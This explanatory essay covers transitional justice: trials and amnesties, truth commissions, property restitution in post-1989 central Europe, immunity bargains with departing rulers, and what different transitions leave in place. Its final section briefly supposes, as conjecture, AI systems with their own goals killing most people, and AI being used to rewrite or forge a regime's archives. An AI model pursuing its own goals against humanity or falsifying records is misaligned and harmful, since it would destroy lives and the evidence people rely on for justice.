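Researchers have long disagreed about whether trials deter later abuses. Kathryn Sikkink argued that they do, while sceptics expected trials to provoke people who could still use force. Olsen, Payne and Reiter took a middle position in *The Justice Balance* (2010), arguing that trials and amnesties work best in combination. All four later worked with Dancy and Marchesi on *Behind Bars and Bargains* (2019), which found that, in the long term, prosecutions were associated with less torture, unlawful killing,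 disappearance and political imprisonment. Amnesties were associated with better protection of civil and political rights, such as free speech and free elections.

Governments do not choose these policies at random, and Dancy and colleagues tried to account for this. A government can prosecute more easily if the old regime left in disgrace, and a weakened army might commit fewer abuses even without trials. The quality of trials also varies. Greece's prosecution of its former military rulers in the 1970s discredited them and helped end the army's interventions in politics. In Nigeria, the prosecution of General Ishaya Bamaiyi took nine years and ended in a disputed acquittal.

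Truth commissions can also reduce the uncertainty of families who do not know what happened to their relatives. South Africa's commission offered amnesty to individuals who fully disclosed their political crimes, and refused most of the roughly 7,000 applications. Statistical studies tend to miss this benefit to families, because learning where a son is buried may matter enormously to his parents without changing any national human rights score.

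### Giving property back

After 1989, new governments in central Europe had to decide what to do about property that communists had confiscated decades earlier. Germany at first favored returning property over paying compensation, and received more than two million claims. Investors hesitated to buy factories that a former owner might reclaim, so parliament soon made exceptions for investors. Czechoslovakia returned much of what the state had taken since the communist coup of February 1948. That cutoff excluded most property taken from Germans after the Second World War and from many Jewish families during it. Hungary mostly compensated former owners with vouchers, and Poland never passed a general restitution law.

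Returning a building does not make up for forty years without it. Suppose a family lost a shop worth 100 in 1950 and got it back, at the same value, in 1991. If they had earned 3 per cent a year on it and reinvested the income, they would have had about 336 by then, so the return repairs less than a third of the loss. Tenants who wronged no one may also have lived upstairs for decades. The longer a regime lasts, the more likely it is that repairing one person's loss will harm another.

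### Punishing rulers or persuading them to leave

A ruler who expects prison has a reason to stay in power. Suppose he values a safe retirement at 6, prison at 0 and fighting on at 4. If he thinks his opponents will keep a promise of immunity with probability k, he should accept only if 6k > 4, which means k is above two thirds.

Pinochet's later legal troubles probably made such promises less believable. British police arrested him in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. He returned home in 2000 and died in 2006 without being convicted. Chilean judges also found a way around his government's amnesty, which covered crimes committed before March 1978. They reasoned that a person who had never reappeared was still kidnapped, so the crime had continued past that date. These cases brought some justice to Chilean families, but they also gave other dictators a reason to doubt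 any deal offered to them.

But immunity also makes a future seizure of power less risky for whoever attempts it. Suppose immunity persuades a ruler whose forces kill 500 people a year to leave four years earlier, which saves 2,000 lives. If another seizure would kill 10,000 people, immunity causes more deaths than it prevents once it raises the chance of one by more than 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate well how much immunity raises that chance. Opponents who offer immunity for seizing power but not for torture may make the ruler somewhat more willing to leave and still deter some future seizures, unless the ruler is also responsible for torture.

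### What each route leaves standing

| How power changes hands | What usually ends | What tends to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by foreign states | The ruler, and sometimes the army and state institutions | War damage, and officials whom the victor needs |
| Popular uprising | The ruler's hold on office | The army, and often the courts and police |
| Palace coup | One person's rule | Almost everything else |
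| Break-up of the territory | Central control | Local officials, with some culprits and records abroad |
| Negotiated change | The monopoly on office | The old rulers' wealth, immunity and constitutional protections |

A new government has the most freedom to act when the old regime has been defeated, but the defeat itself causes more deaths and rarely removes all the old personnel. In 1957, for example, 77 per cent of senior officials in West Germany's justice ministry were former Nazi party members. When a state breaks up, the guilty can end up beyond the reach of the new government's courts. In 2019 a Lithuanian court convicted 67 former Soviet officers and officials over the killings in Vilnius in January 1991, nearly all of them in their absence.

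Negotiated change has the best record of producing accountable government, but it also tends to give departing rulers the most protection. People who choose it may have to wait a generation for repair. Even after a clear election victory, as in Poland, the old government's appointees can block repair. If the alternative is a war, the delay may be worth accepting, because the deaths would be permanent, whereas later governments can change a constitution.

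### Harms that AI could make permanent

The worst harm that AI might add, though this remains conjecture, is the killing of most people, either by a ruler who no longer needed subjects or by AI systems with their own goals.

Losing the historical record would require less new technology. Protesters occupied Stasi offices in the winter of 1989–90 and saved many of the files that officers were destroying. Since 1992, people have been able to ask to read their own files. If AI systems kept all of a regime's records, they could delete or rewrite them within minutes, perhaps adding forged evidence against the regime's opponents. A later government might then be unable to identify the dead, return children to their families or prove who owned a house. No regime has yet falsified its whole archive this way. Opponents could reduce the danger now by keeping copies of records abroad.

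Permanent changes to people's preferences are a more speculative harm. Four decades of East German communism shifted opinions about the welfare state by about fifteen percentage points, but did not stop East Germans from bringing down the government in 1989. MacAskill's hypothetical subjects, designed from the start to support a regime, would be a far more extreme case. Nobody has shown that a government could engineer such lasting loyalty in people, or that anyone could reverse it.

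If a regime could design people to be loyal, the usual remedies would fail. These people would have no earlier views to recover, unlike indoctrinated adults, who may remember having thought differently. A new government that altered them again without their consent would repeat the wrong it was trying to repair. If it left them as they were and held a free election, they might vote the old regime back in.
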